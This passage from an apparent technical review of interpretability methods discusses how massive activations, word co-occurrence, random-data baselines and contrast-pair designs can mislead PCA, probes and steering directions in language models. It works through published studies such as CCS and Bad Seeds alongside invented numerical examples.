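With $b=4$ and $p=0.05$, each word has a variance of 0.76, less than the 1.00 of the concept in the first example, so neither word alone would determine the first component. If the words always occur together, like the parts of a fixed name, then $\rho=1$ and their joint variance is 1.52, which is enough to determine it. A correlation of about 0.32 is enough for their joint variance to match the concept's.

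Searching for a single "pair feature" could therefore miss the cause. A researcher would also need to check whether two ordinary word features tend to be active in the same texts.

### Massive activations

The most extreme measured case comes from massive activations rather than a concept or a pair of words. These are unusually large values that occur in a few dimensions and at a few token positions, often the first. Earlier studies found that they can be mostly independent of the input and linked them to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect on PCA in the middle layers of ten models. The first component's share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

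They then repeated PCA without the first position of each sequence (about 1% of the tokens), and again without the tokenizer's special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker. The table shows the percentage of the variance explained by the first component, for sequences of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
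| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Nearly all the dominance comes from the first position in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but not in Pythia or Qwen, so dropping the first token is not a general remedy. The effect of dropping it also depends on whether the input has a start marker. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without one, the first component still had 91% of the variance after they left out the first position.

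Filtering by size works better in at least one model where outliers are hard to locate in advance. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed every activation more than five times as long as the median. This excluded 0.8% of the activations and reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. So few points can have this effect if they are far enough from the rest. By the inequality above, if the outliers all lay at one point, they would have to be about 200 times as far from the ordinary activations as those typically are from their own mean.

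These measurements treat each token's activation as a separate data point. A study with one vector per text could avoid outliers at the first position by using the last token. Averaging over all tokens would introduce an effect of text length. A first-position outlier with a norm of 200 adds a vector of norm 4 to the average over a 50-token text but only norm 2 to the average over a 100-token text, so the first component might order the texts by length.

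Activation size can still affect principal components when only the last token is used. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) recorded the last prompt token's activation in Gemma 3 4B for 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or unclear. At layer 12, the first component accounted for 92.2% of the variance and correlated at 0.99995 with the activation's length. After Lee rescaled every activation to length one, the first component's share fell to 26.1%.

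Lee's statements did not cluster by label in the PCA plots, but a linear probe on the same layer distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.69, and a probe on layer 18 reached 0.79. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so chance is 0.5.) The probes were tested on families of statements that were not in their training data, and classifiers based on words or characters scored at most 0.52. All the coherent statements were controls written for the experiment, so the probes may have detected some other property of the controls, but the PCA plots did not show that difference either.

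A dominant component can also distort the evaluation of sparse autoencoders. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. If that component has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the first component}}{\text{unexplained share overall}}\approx\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

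With $w_1$ close to one, even a very small overall error can hide a large error in everything else.

The model relies on the component's outliers for its attention sinks, so Delisle and Tan remove the component before the SAE and add it back afterwards. A component can be important for the model's computation even if it is irrelevant to the concept a researcher is studying.

### Word length and features that occur together

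Properties of words can also hide a relation between concepts. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for parallelograms in the activations of Gemma-2-2b. For example, Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern would form one if the step from Austria to Vienna were the same as the step from Switzerland to Bern. They found that the first principal component at layer 0 mainly represented word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, which displaced its activation and distorted the parallelogram.

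Li and colleagues call such directions distractors and could not always link them to a clear linguistic property. They removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses labels to find directions along which groups differ a lot relative to the variation within each group. The parallelograms and clusters improved greatly. Some improvement is expected on the data used to fit LDA, because LDA is fitted to find directions that tighten the labelled groups.

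The invented example with the correlated pair shows why labels help. With a noise variance of 0.25, LDA would give the direction $0.998u+0.065v$, which is almost exactly the concept's own direction, whereas PCA gave $0.51u+0.86v$. The pair varies a lot among texts that have the concept, so LDA gives it little weight. If the pair occurred in every text with the concept and in no other text, it would not vary within either group, and LDA could not separate it from the concept.

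The same study found that SAE features tend to point in similar directions if they are often active together. Li and colleagues grouped features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b by how often they were active in the same block of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. Features for code and mathematics, for example, lay in one region and features for English prose in another. The match between groups and directions was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels on one measure and 74 above the level for random directions on another. Features with similar directions add to the variance of the same component, especially if they are also active in the same texts.

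### The closest measurements to a token-pair component

The closest thing to a measured token-pair component comes from Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom's study of SAE features that are active together. They found a group of features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b that are active on the token "of". PCA on the values of these features separated "one of", "some of" and "all of". The activations were all recorded at the same token, so the differences must come from the surrounding text, most likely the preceding word.

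The plot also followed meaning to some extent. Phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of" lay between "some of" and "all of", and the relative strengths of two features varied with the quantity. Because each quantity has its own wording, the plot alone cannot show whether the component represents the phrase or the amount. In GPT-2, another group was active mostly inside the web addresses of social media posts. PCA separated these tokens by their number of characters and their position in the address, which are properties of form.

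Clarke and colleagues found both examples by searching the plots for interpretable cases, and both concern a few features that the researchers had already grouped. The examples do not show that a phrase dominates a component of the full activations. Co-occurrence also fell as the SAEs grew larger, so some of it may result from the coarse features of small SAEs.

Token patterns also appear in other kinds of data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes streaks of tokens that follow the same pattern, such as the end of a sentence followed by a capitalised word. These streaks appear in plots of susceptibilities, a separate measurement with one value per attention head, so they are not direct evidence about activations.

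Components of activations can also mix relevant and irrelevant words. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examines ten components meant to capture a model's tendency to agree with its user. Multiplying a direction by the model's output matrix gives a list of the tokens that the direction promotes. One end of the components promoted words such as "reasoning" and "fact", while the other promoted words of agreement such as "indeed" and "correct", along with rare programming tokens such as "MockMvc" with no clear connection to agreement. The list shows which tokens a direction favours in the output, but it doesn't show which input tokens caused the variance.

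A published experiment that isolates a token pair as the cause of a principal component is hard to find, and there may not be one yet, but the controls such an experiment would need already exist. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests whether features detect a word pair or just one of its words. For each of 1,500 common pairs, it uses 1,600 samples that contain both words and 800 for each word without the other.

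A similar design could test a component. The researcher would write four versions of each text, with both words, only the first, only the second, or neither, and compute

$$\Delta=h_{\text{both}}-h_{\text{first}}-h_{\text{second}}+h_{\text{neither}}$$

$\Delta$ is zero if the words only add separate vectors, but if the combination adds a vector of its own, $\Delta$ equals that vector. The researcher would then run PCA on the versions without the pair. If the pair caused the first component, that component should lose most of its variance or change direction, while replacing equally common words elsewhere in the texts should have little effect.

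### Patterns that random data can also produce

A geometric pattern can be misleading even if no particular word causes it. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* represents categories of words as polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, such as triangles and tetrahedra. It also relates hierarchies of concepts to right angles, so the direction for "animal" should be at right angles to the step from "animal" to "mammal". The expected patterns appeared in Gemma and Llama 3 models.

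In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the patterns were specific to meaningful categories. They found similar right angles and polytopes for made-up categories of random, unrelated objects, and again for animal categories when they replaced the model's trained output vectors with random ones. Even joy and sadness were at right angles, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

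Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 2,048 dimensions, as in the Gemma model, the standard deviation is about 0.022, so most random pairs lie within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. The original method also whitens the vectors, rescaling them to have the same variance in every direction and no correlation between directions, which pushes them further towards right angles. Polytopes are just as easy to obtain, because a few random points in so many dimensions almost never lie inside the shape formed by the others.

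Right angles and polytopes are weak evidence that models represent hierarchies, because meaningless categories pass the same test, though models may still represent them. Whitening would also prevent a token pair from dominating PCA by giving every direction equal variance, but it would remove any extra variance along the concept's direction too.

PCA needs its own baseline for random data. Suppose that 100 activations with 4,096 dimensions are pure noise with equal variance in every direction. The first component will account for about 1.3% of the variance in the sample, by a standard result on random matrices. This is well above the 1/4,096, or 0.02%, that each direction contributes to the noise itself, because PCA picks out the direction in which this small set of points happens to vary most. A researcher can estimate the baseline for real data by shuffling the values of each coordinate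 separately across the texts and running PCA again.

### Components and circles that follow meaning

Some leading components do correspond to meaning. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compares human ratings of words with those words' positions along 32 semantic directions in language models. In both the ratings and the models, the first component closely matched the contrast between positive and negative evaluation, while the second and third matched less well. Steering a model along one semantic direction also changed its behaviour on related ones, which suggests that the shared geometry affects the model's behaviour. These side effects were much weaker in a 70-billion-parameter model than in a 3-billion-parameter one, but so were the intended effects of steering.

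The best-known geometric pattern is the circle of weekdays or months, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE can represent a point on a circle with two features, but both must be active for most points, so the sparsity penalty favours many features that each cover a short stretch. Features for neighbouring stretches have similar directions, so a search for groups of similar features can find the whole circle.

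Engels and colleagues divided the features of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 groups by the cosine similarity of their directions. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from that group's features alone and ran PCA on them. To check whether the resulting pattern was truly two-dimensional, they tested whether a rotation could split it into two independent quantities and whether it was a mixture of lower-dimensional patterns that never occurred together. On the combined score from both tests, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

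The circles usually appeared on the second and third components. The first component tracked "intensity", which corresponds to the circle's radius, so a researcher who looked only at the first component would have missed the order of the days. Restricting PCA to one group of features also kept unrelated sources of variance, such as massive activations, from dominating the result.

A circle can still arise from word statistics without a language model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each chunk of Wikipedia text. Neighbouring months tend to occur together, so "January" appears more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". When the researchers ran PCA on these records for the twelve month words, the first two components showed the months in a circle.

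The mathematics is simple if the covariance between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Number the months $j=0,\dots,11$ and let $\gamma_d$ be the covariance between months $d$ steps apart. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are then waves around the year, $\cos(2\pi kj/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi kj/12)$, with eigenvalues

$$\lambda_k=\sum_{d=0}^{11}\gamma_d\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}$$

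For example, suppose each month has variance 1, covariance 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and covariance 0 with the rest. Then $\lambda_0=2$, $\lambda_1\approx1.87$ and $\lambda_2=1.5$, and the later values are smaller. The wave for $k=0$ has the same value in every month, so it disappears when PCA treats the months as points and subtracts their mean. The two waves for $k=1$ then come first, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

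Prieto and colleagues also trained a small autoencoder to compress the word records, and its vectors for the months formed a circle too. This makes it plausible that similar circles in language models come from co-occurrence. It does not show whether a language model uses the circle, which Engels and colleagues tested by changing the activations.

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. A linear probe on the first five principal components located the starting day or month on a circle. The researchers moved that position to another day or month, replaced the rest of the activation with its average, and measured how far the model's preference shifted to the answer for the new starting point. In early layers,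 this had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the new day.

Engels and colleagues repeated the weekday test in Mistral with the plane they had found by clustering SAE features. At layer 8, this plane was slightly less effective than one fitted directly to the activations. When they applied both planes to layer 6, the SAE plane still worked well, while the fitted one had almost no effect. Changing the position in the SAE plane changed Mistral's answers, so the plane had a causal role in the task.

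GPT-2's results show why such a test is necessary. Its weekdays and months form clear circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give. GPT-2 might use its circles for something else, but the plots cannot show whether it does.

Interventions can also distinguish geometry that comes from co-occurrence from geometry that a model needs for a task. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The network still developed a map, because coordinates are useful for the task. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. A principal component that follows a token pair could look just as orderly, but removing it would not affect the model's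 handling of the concept unless the model used the pair as a cue.

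## Principal components of contrast pairs

In an ordinary collection of texts, differences in subject, length and incidental words add variance that can hide a concept. Researchers who already know which concept they want often try to cancel this variance by writing texts in contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair are meant to differ only in the concept, so subtracting one text's activation from the other's should leave only the concept. The researchers then take the first principal component of many such differences and name it after the concept. But any other consistent difference within the pairs also remains after the subtraction, and some designs remove the concept itself.

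### What the subtraction keeps

Let $p_i$ and $n_i$ be the activations for the positive and negative texts of pair $i$. Their difference is

$$d_i=p_i-n_i=c+r+e_i$$

Here $c$ is the effect of the concept, $r$ is the effect of anything else that separates the two texts in the same way in every pair, and $e_i$ is a remainder that averages to zero. Suppose a researcher contrasts female and male writers with pairs such as "My husband cried during the vows" and "My wife cried during the vows". Every pair swaps the same two words, so $r$ includes the difference between the vectors for "husband" and "wife". Adding more pairs of this kind averages out $e_i$ but leaves $r$ unchanged. To shrink $r$, the researcher needs pairs that reveal the writer's gender through other words.

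Standard PCA subtracts the mean difference $\bar d$ before looking for the leading direction, but some versions of the method skip this step. The two versions are related by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_id_i^\top=\bar d\,\bar d^\top+C_d$$

where $C_d$ is the covariance matrix of the differences. Without centring, the leading direction can follow $\bar d$, which is $c+r$. With centring, only $C_d$ remains, and everything that is the same in every pair disappears. Centred PCA can therefore find a concept only if its effect varies from pair to pair.

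### The gender direction in word embeddings

The best-known early use of the method was on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News articles. They chose ten word pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They subtracted the vectors within each pair, scaled the differences to length one and ran PCA on them.

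The first component explained most of the variance, far more than any other. For comparison, Bolukbasi and colleagues drew ten random vectors of length one, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. For the random vectors, the share of variance explained declined only gradually from one component to the next. By a rough calculation, the largest share would be about 13%, compared with 10% if all ten were equal. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that the first component of the real differences probably captures gender.

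The algorithm in the same paper keeps the mean difference. It subtracts each pair's average from both members, which leaves two half-differences of opposite sign. The outer product of each with itself is the same, so the resulting matrix is proportional to the uncentred sum above.

The comparison with random vectors shows that the ten differences share a direction more than chance would produce, but not that the direction represents gender, especially since three of the ten pairs are forms of the same pronouns. Better evidence comes from a test in which crowdworkers listed words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and words with a gender stereotype, such as "sewing". Classifying each word by whether it was closer to "she" or "he" gave the expected answer for 92% of the first list and 89% of the second. Using "Mary" and "John" instead gave the expected answer for only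 75% of the first list.

The direction also reflects how people use words. "Male" and "female" both fell on its female side, with "female" further along. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "male nurse" may explain this, since writers often say "male" where they would otherwise expect a woman.

### Choosing and pairing the seed words

Researchers call the words that define such a direction seed words. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 widely cited papers and tested how much the choice of seed words matters. They trained new embeddings on smaller collections of text, including New York Times articles from April to June 2016, and repeated the training on 20 resampled versions of each collection.

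With the original gender pairs, one component again dominated. The words at its female end were "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant". The male end had "his" and "himself", but also "baseball", "pitching" and "syndergaard", the surname of a New York Mets pitcher. None of the seed words is related to baseball, but the newspaper's sports coverage that spring was enough to place the baseball terms near the male end.

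Antoniak and Mimno then kept the same seed words but shuffled the pairs, so that "mother" might go with "his". The dominant component disappeared, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" now lay together at one end. A simple model shows why. Suppose the two words of pair $i$ have vectors $m_i+g$ and $m_i-g$, where $m_i$ is their shared meaning and $g$ is gender. Subtracting one from the other leaves $2g$. If the second word comes from pair $j$ instead, the difference is

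$$(m_i+g)-(m_j-g)=2g+m_i-m_j$$

so differences in family role or part of speech now add variance. The difference between the two sets' average vectors is still $2g$, because an average does not depend on the pairing.

For seed words about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling the pairs instead produced a first component that explained more variance than the original pairs' first component did. A first component that explains a large share of the variance therefore doesn't prove that the pairs isolate the intended concept. Antoniak and Mimno also cite work by Sedoc and Ungar in which changing the type of seed word, for example from pronouns to names, changed the direction. Some of the resulting directions represented age instead of gender.

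van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments without the original code and reproduced most of the results, including the occasional cases where shuffled pairs explain more variance. Antoniak and Mimno had found that seed sets with similar average vectors give weaker components, with a correlation of −0.67 for artificial sets. Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues found the same trend in Wikipedia and New York Times text, but little or none in book reviews.

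### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied a related idea to whole texts. They wanted to find a direction for truth without labelling any statements as true or false. They turned a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", only one of which is correct.

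The label words differ in every pair, so they would otherwise dominate the differences in activations. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, subtracting each group's mean activation and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the average effect of the labels. The effect of truth remains because "Yes" is correct in some pairs and "No" in others, so its sign changes from pair to pair.

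The PCA version takes the first principal component of the normalised differences and sorts the pairs by whether their score is above or below zero. The paper's rationale is that a direction that separates examples well should have high variance. The paper also points out a weakness in this reasoning, since a network could scale a direction up or down without changing its behaviour, as long as later layers compensated.

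Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe with a special loss instead. If the probe gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, the loss for one pair is

$$\bigl[p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term discourages the probe from giving both texts a probability of one half.

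This loss may contribute little to CCS's performance, even though it seems to use a special property of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, cite an argument by Scott Emmons that most of the performance comes from the contrast pairs. In the original experiments, PCA on the same pairs was about 97–98% as effective as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues largely confirm this. In their own tests, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

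Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, set out a mathematical reason for the similarity. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the two texts along some direction, each with mean zero after normalisation. The variance that PCA maximises is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\mathbb{E}[X^2]+\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on the differences therefore favours the same two properties as the CCS loss.

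Neither method has a way to single out truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property $h$ of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, can minimise the CCS loss. If the probe outputs $h$ for the "Yes" text and $1-h$ for the "No" text, the two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof does not show that a linear probe can compute every such property or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

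### The "banana" and "shed" experiments

Their first experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The two texts in each pair contained the same review, followed by a statement that its sentiment was "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. The researchers then added a word unrelated to the review to the end of both texts, using "Banana" in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half.

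CCS and PCA predicted the sentiment of the reviews well without the added words, but accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the words were included. PCA then separated the "banana" pairs from the "shed" pairs with high accuracy. CCS gave mixed results over 50 random starting points, but many of its probes separated the two words perfectly. The activations still contained the sentiment, which appeared as a weaker grouping in the PCA plot.

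In a more natural version, the prompt stated that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's stated opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

A third experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. In the prompt's examples, she named the topics of texts correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts, but PCA stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the failure on three other models.

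Even a reasonable choice of prompt affected accuracy. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally raised accuracy, especially for PCA. The effects on the other models were less systematic.

### Why a shared word survives the subtraction

The word "banana" occurs in both texts of a pair, so it would cancel if it only added a fixed vector. It still affects the result because, according to Laurito and colleagues, it also interacts with the label.

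A simplified version of their argument uses three variables. Let $s$ be $+1$ for the text with the label "positive" and $-1$ for the text with "negative". Let $t_i$ be $+1$ if the review is positive and $-1$ if it is negative, and let $w_i$ be $+1$ for "banana" and $-1$ for "shed". Suppose the activation is

$$h_i(s)=\mu_i+s\,\ell+w_i\,b+s\,t_i\,k+s\,w_i\,m$$

The vector $\mu_i$ depends only on the review, $\ell$ is the effect of the label and $b$ is the effect of the added word. The term with $k$ depends on whether the label is correct, and the term with $m$ depends on the combination of label and added word. The difference within a pair is

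$$h_i(+1)-h_i(-1)=2\ell+2t_i\,k+2w_i\,m$$

The vector $m$ remains after the word's own vector $b$ cancels. If both kinds of review and both words are equally common, centring removes $2\ell$ and leaves the other two terms. If $k$ and $m$ are also at right angles and the words are unrelated to the reviews, the variance condition for a token pair implies that the first component follows the added word whenever $m$ is longer than $k$.

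According to the equation, changing the label shifts the activation by $2(\ell+m)$ when "banana" follows and by $2(\ell-m)$ when "shed" follows. Any difference in how the label registers at these two words is therefore enough to produce $m$, and the model does not need a dedicated feature for "positive and banana". Laurito and colleagues read the activations at the final token, which in their version was the added word, so this interaction had an unusually good chance of dominating.

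Even if such interactions are common, an ordinary probe trained to recognise the label on "banana" texts can work on "shed" texts, because it can use $\ell$. If $\ell$ and $m$ are at right angles, the label's shifts in the two sets of texts have a dot product of $4(\lVert\ell\rVert^2-\lVert m\rVert^2)$, which is positive as long as the label's main effect is larger than the interaction. Normalisation removes $\ell$, and the shifts then point in opposite directions. An interaction too small to make an ordinary probe fail can therefore dominate a contrast-pair component.

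Truth has the same mathematical form as the distractor, because it also depends on a combination of the label and something in the rest of the text. No rule for subtracting or centring can keep every interaction that represents truth and remove all the others.

The same equation suggests another reading of the Alice experiment. If $w_i$ now stands for Alice's stated opinion, $s\,w_i$ is $+1$ exactly when the final label repeats the word in her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may show only whether the two words are identical, in which case the component would depend on a pair of tokens rather than a character's belief.

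### Removing a distractor by clustering

Laurito and colleagues use the average of each pair to find distractors. In the simplified model, this average is $\mu_i+w_i\,b$, which contains the added word but neither the label nor its correctness. They cluster these averages and normalise each cluster separately. Within the "banana" cluster, the term $2w_i\,m$ is constant, so centring removes it.

The table shows accuracy on review sentiment for Mistral-7B with added random words. Logistic regression, which uses the correct labels, reached 0.94.

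| Method | Usual normalisation | Normalisation by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on differences | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |

These words were unrelated to the sentiment by design, whereas a surface cue is correlated with the concept. If "banana" occurred only in positive reviews, $t_i$ would be constant within the "banana" group, and normalising that group would remove both the word and the sentiment. Clustering therefore helps least with the words most likely to be mistaken for the concept.

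### Tests with less artificial distractors

The experiments don't show how often the problem occurs in practice, since few real datasets have a word like "banana" at the end of half their texts. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several other methods with more varied distractors. One test used Llama 3.1 8B and pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers chose one solution from each pair at random and altered it or the text around it.

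Saying that a character agreed with the chosen solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Stylistic features can thus be consistent and easy to see without greatly affecting accuracy. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more prominent in the model's activations.

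They also used political statements that had both a truth rating and a party leaning. When they asked in the prompt whether a statement was true, every method's predictions still matched its party leaning better than its truth rating, except those from combinations of many PCA components. Party leaning is part of a statement's meaning, so removing individual words might not have solved the problem.

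In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements that differed only by the word "not", then made control versions that replaced it with the meaningless string "ttt". Across 16 models, the replacement worsened the scores of only those that had consistently separated harmful from safe statements. In those models, the probe must have responded to more than the presence of an extra token, but it could still have responded to the word "not" itself, which the control also removed.

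### When centring removes the concept

CCS and its PCA version rely on the true label being "Yes" in some pairs and "No" in others. If every proposed answer in the training set is correct, "Yes" is always the true label, $t_i$ is constant, and normalisation should remove truth along with the label words. Canavan and colleagues tested this with the mathematics problems. Training only on correct solutions made CCS and PCA much worse. But to their surprise, training only on incorrect solutions worked at least as well as training on a balanced set. This may be because the model did not represent all the incorrect solutions as wrong, so its internal estimate of correctness still varied.

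The failure is complete when the positive text is the same in every pair. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for oceans and compares the prompt "Tell me about oceans" with the same prompt about $N$ other subjects. Let $p$ be the activation for the ocean prompt, $n_i$ the activations for the others and $\bar n$ their mean. Then

$$d_i=p-n_i,\qquad \bar d=p-\bar n$$

and centring gives

$$d_i-\bar d=(p-n_i)-(p-\bar n)=-(n_i-\bar n)$$

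The activation $p$ has cancelled. The minus sign disappears when each vector is multiplied by itself, so

$$C_d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(n_i-\bar n)(n_i-\bar n)^\top=C_n$$

The covariance matrix of the differences equals that of the comparison prompts alone, so the two have the same principal components. Replacing "oceans" with "justice" or "trumpets" would give the same direction, up to an arbitrary sign. Centring subtracts the difference of means, $p-\bar n$, which is the part that contains the concept.

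The blog post *Two bugs in repeng* describes a case of this mistake involving repeng, a software library that computes directions for steering a model's output. With a fixed positive prompt, the library's PCA option returned a direction that had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negatives at every layer. This value follows from the proof, so the measurement confirms what the code does but adds no evidence about language models. PCA directions computed from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference of means. The post makes no claim about the library's normal use, in which the positive texts vary too.

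Even when the positive texts vary, if a concept adds the same vector $c$ to every one, centring removes it, and the first component follows whatever varies most between the pairs. One remedy is to reverse the subtraction in a random half of the pairs. This leaves each $d_id_i^\top$ unchanged but brings the mean close to zero, so centring removes little. Linear artificial tomography, which runs PCA on differences between randomly paired activations, has a similar effect when the pairs mix positive and negative examples in either order.

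### How comparison words shape a difference of means

The difference of means avoids the centring problem and does not depend on how the texts are paired. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts per task in Gemma-2 models, and the difference of means was among the best. But the difference of means keeps all of $c+r$, including any word or style that separates the two groups.

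The benchmark's training data illustrate the risk, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones. The difference of means therefore includes any difference in style between the two models. Part of the evaluation checks for this with harder negative examples, also written by GPT-4o-mini, that use a related word in another sense. A direction that tracked only GPT-4o-mini's style would misclassify these as positive.

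With a single positive prompt, the choice of comparison words matters in a simple way. For two comparison sets $A$ and $B$, the resulting vectors are $v_A=p-\bar n_A$ and $v_B=p-\bar n_B$, so

$$v_A-v_B=\bar n_B-\bar n_A$$

Changing the comparison set shifts every concept's vector by the same amount. If the comparison prompts are about kitchen equipment, the "ocean" vector will include whatever the model encodes about water, landscapes and large things. If they are about lakes and rivers, most of that will cancel, leaving mainly what distinguishes an ocean from other bodies of water. Both vectors correctly measure how "ocean" differs from the comparison prompts used.

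A larger comparison set reduces only chance variation. If two sets each contain $N$ words drawn independently from the same population, the typical distance between their means is $\sqrt{2/N}$ times the typical distance of one word's activation from the population mean. With 100 words in each set, the ratio is about 14%. If the sets come from different populations, such as kitchen equipment and bodies of water, their means will still differ however large the sets are.

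High stability is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the named concept. In the repeng example, both halves of the data used the same ocean prompt and the same kind of comparison words, so the two vectors would have been similar even if much of what they shared had nothing to do with oceans. Similarly, if the women's texts are about weddings and the men's are about gardening, a vector for female writers will be stable but will reflect the subject as well as any trace of gender. Comparing men and women who write about the same subject would remove that difference, but each group would still use some words more often than the other.

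## What the wording of a text predicts about its author

A difference of means includes every word that one group uses more than the other, even words that predict the group poorly. A trained probe gives the most weight to whatever predicts the label best, so one reliable cue can determine the probe's output even if the activations also contain a real signal of the attribute. Some of the best-known demographic probes were trained on conversations full of such cues, and a classifier that only counts words and characters is about as accurate as they are.

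### How a probe divides its weight

In an invented example, texts by women and men are equally common, and their activations differ along two perpendicular directions. The word "husband" occurs in 95% of the women's texts and 5% of the men's, and it adds 2 along the first direction, where the noise has a variance of 0.1. The second direction represents the model's estimate of the writer's gender, which averages 1 for women and 0 for men, with a noise variance of 0.5. Within each group, the word and the estimate are unrelated.

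Linear discriminant analysis sets the probe's weights to $w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean activations of the two groups and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within them. Here each weight is just the difference between the group means divided by the variance within the groups:

$$w_{\text{cue}}=\frac{2\,(0.95-0.05)}{2^2\times0.95\times0.05+0.1}=\frac{1.8}{0.29}\approx6.2,\qquad w_{\text{attribute}}=\frac{1}{0.5}=2$$

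The probe classifies a writer as a woman when the weighted sum is above the midpoint between the two groups' averages. It is right 99.9% of the time on the 95% of texts where a woman mentions a husband or a man doesn't, but only 1.6% of the time on the other 5%. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so it would look like an excellent gender probe in a test on similar texts. The model's own estimate would be right only 76% of the time overall, but it would also be right 76% of the time on the 5% of texts where the probe usually fails.

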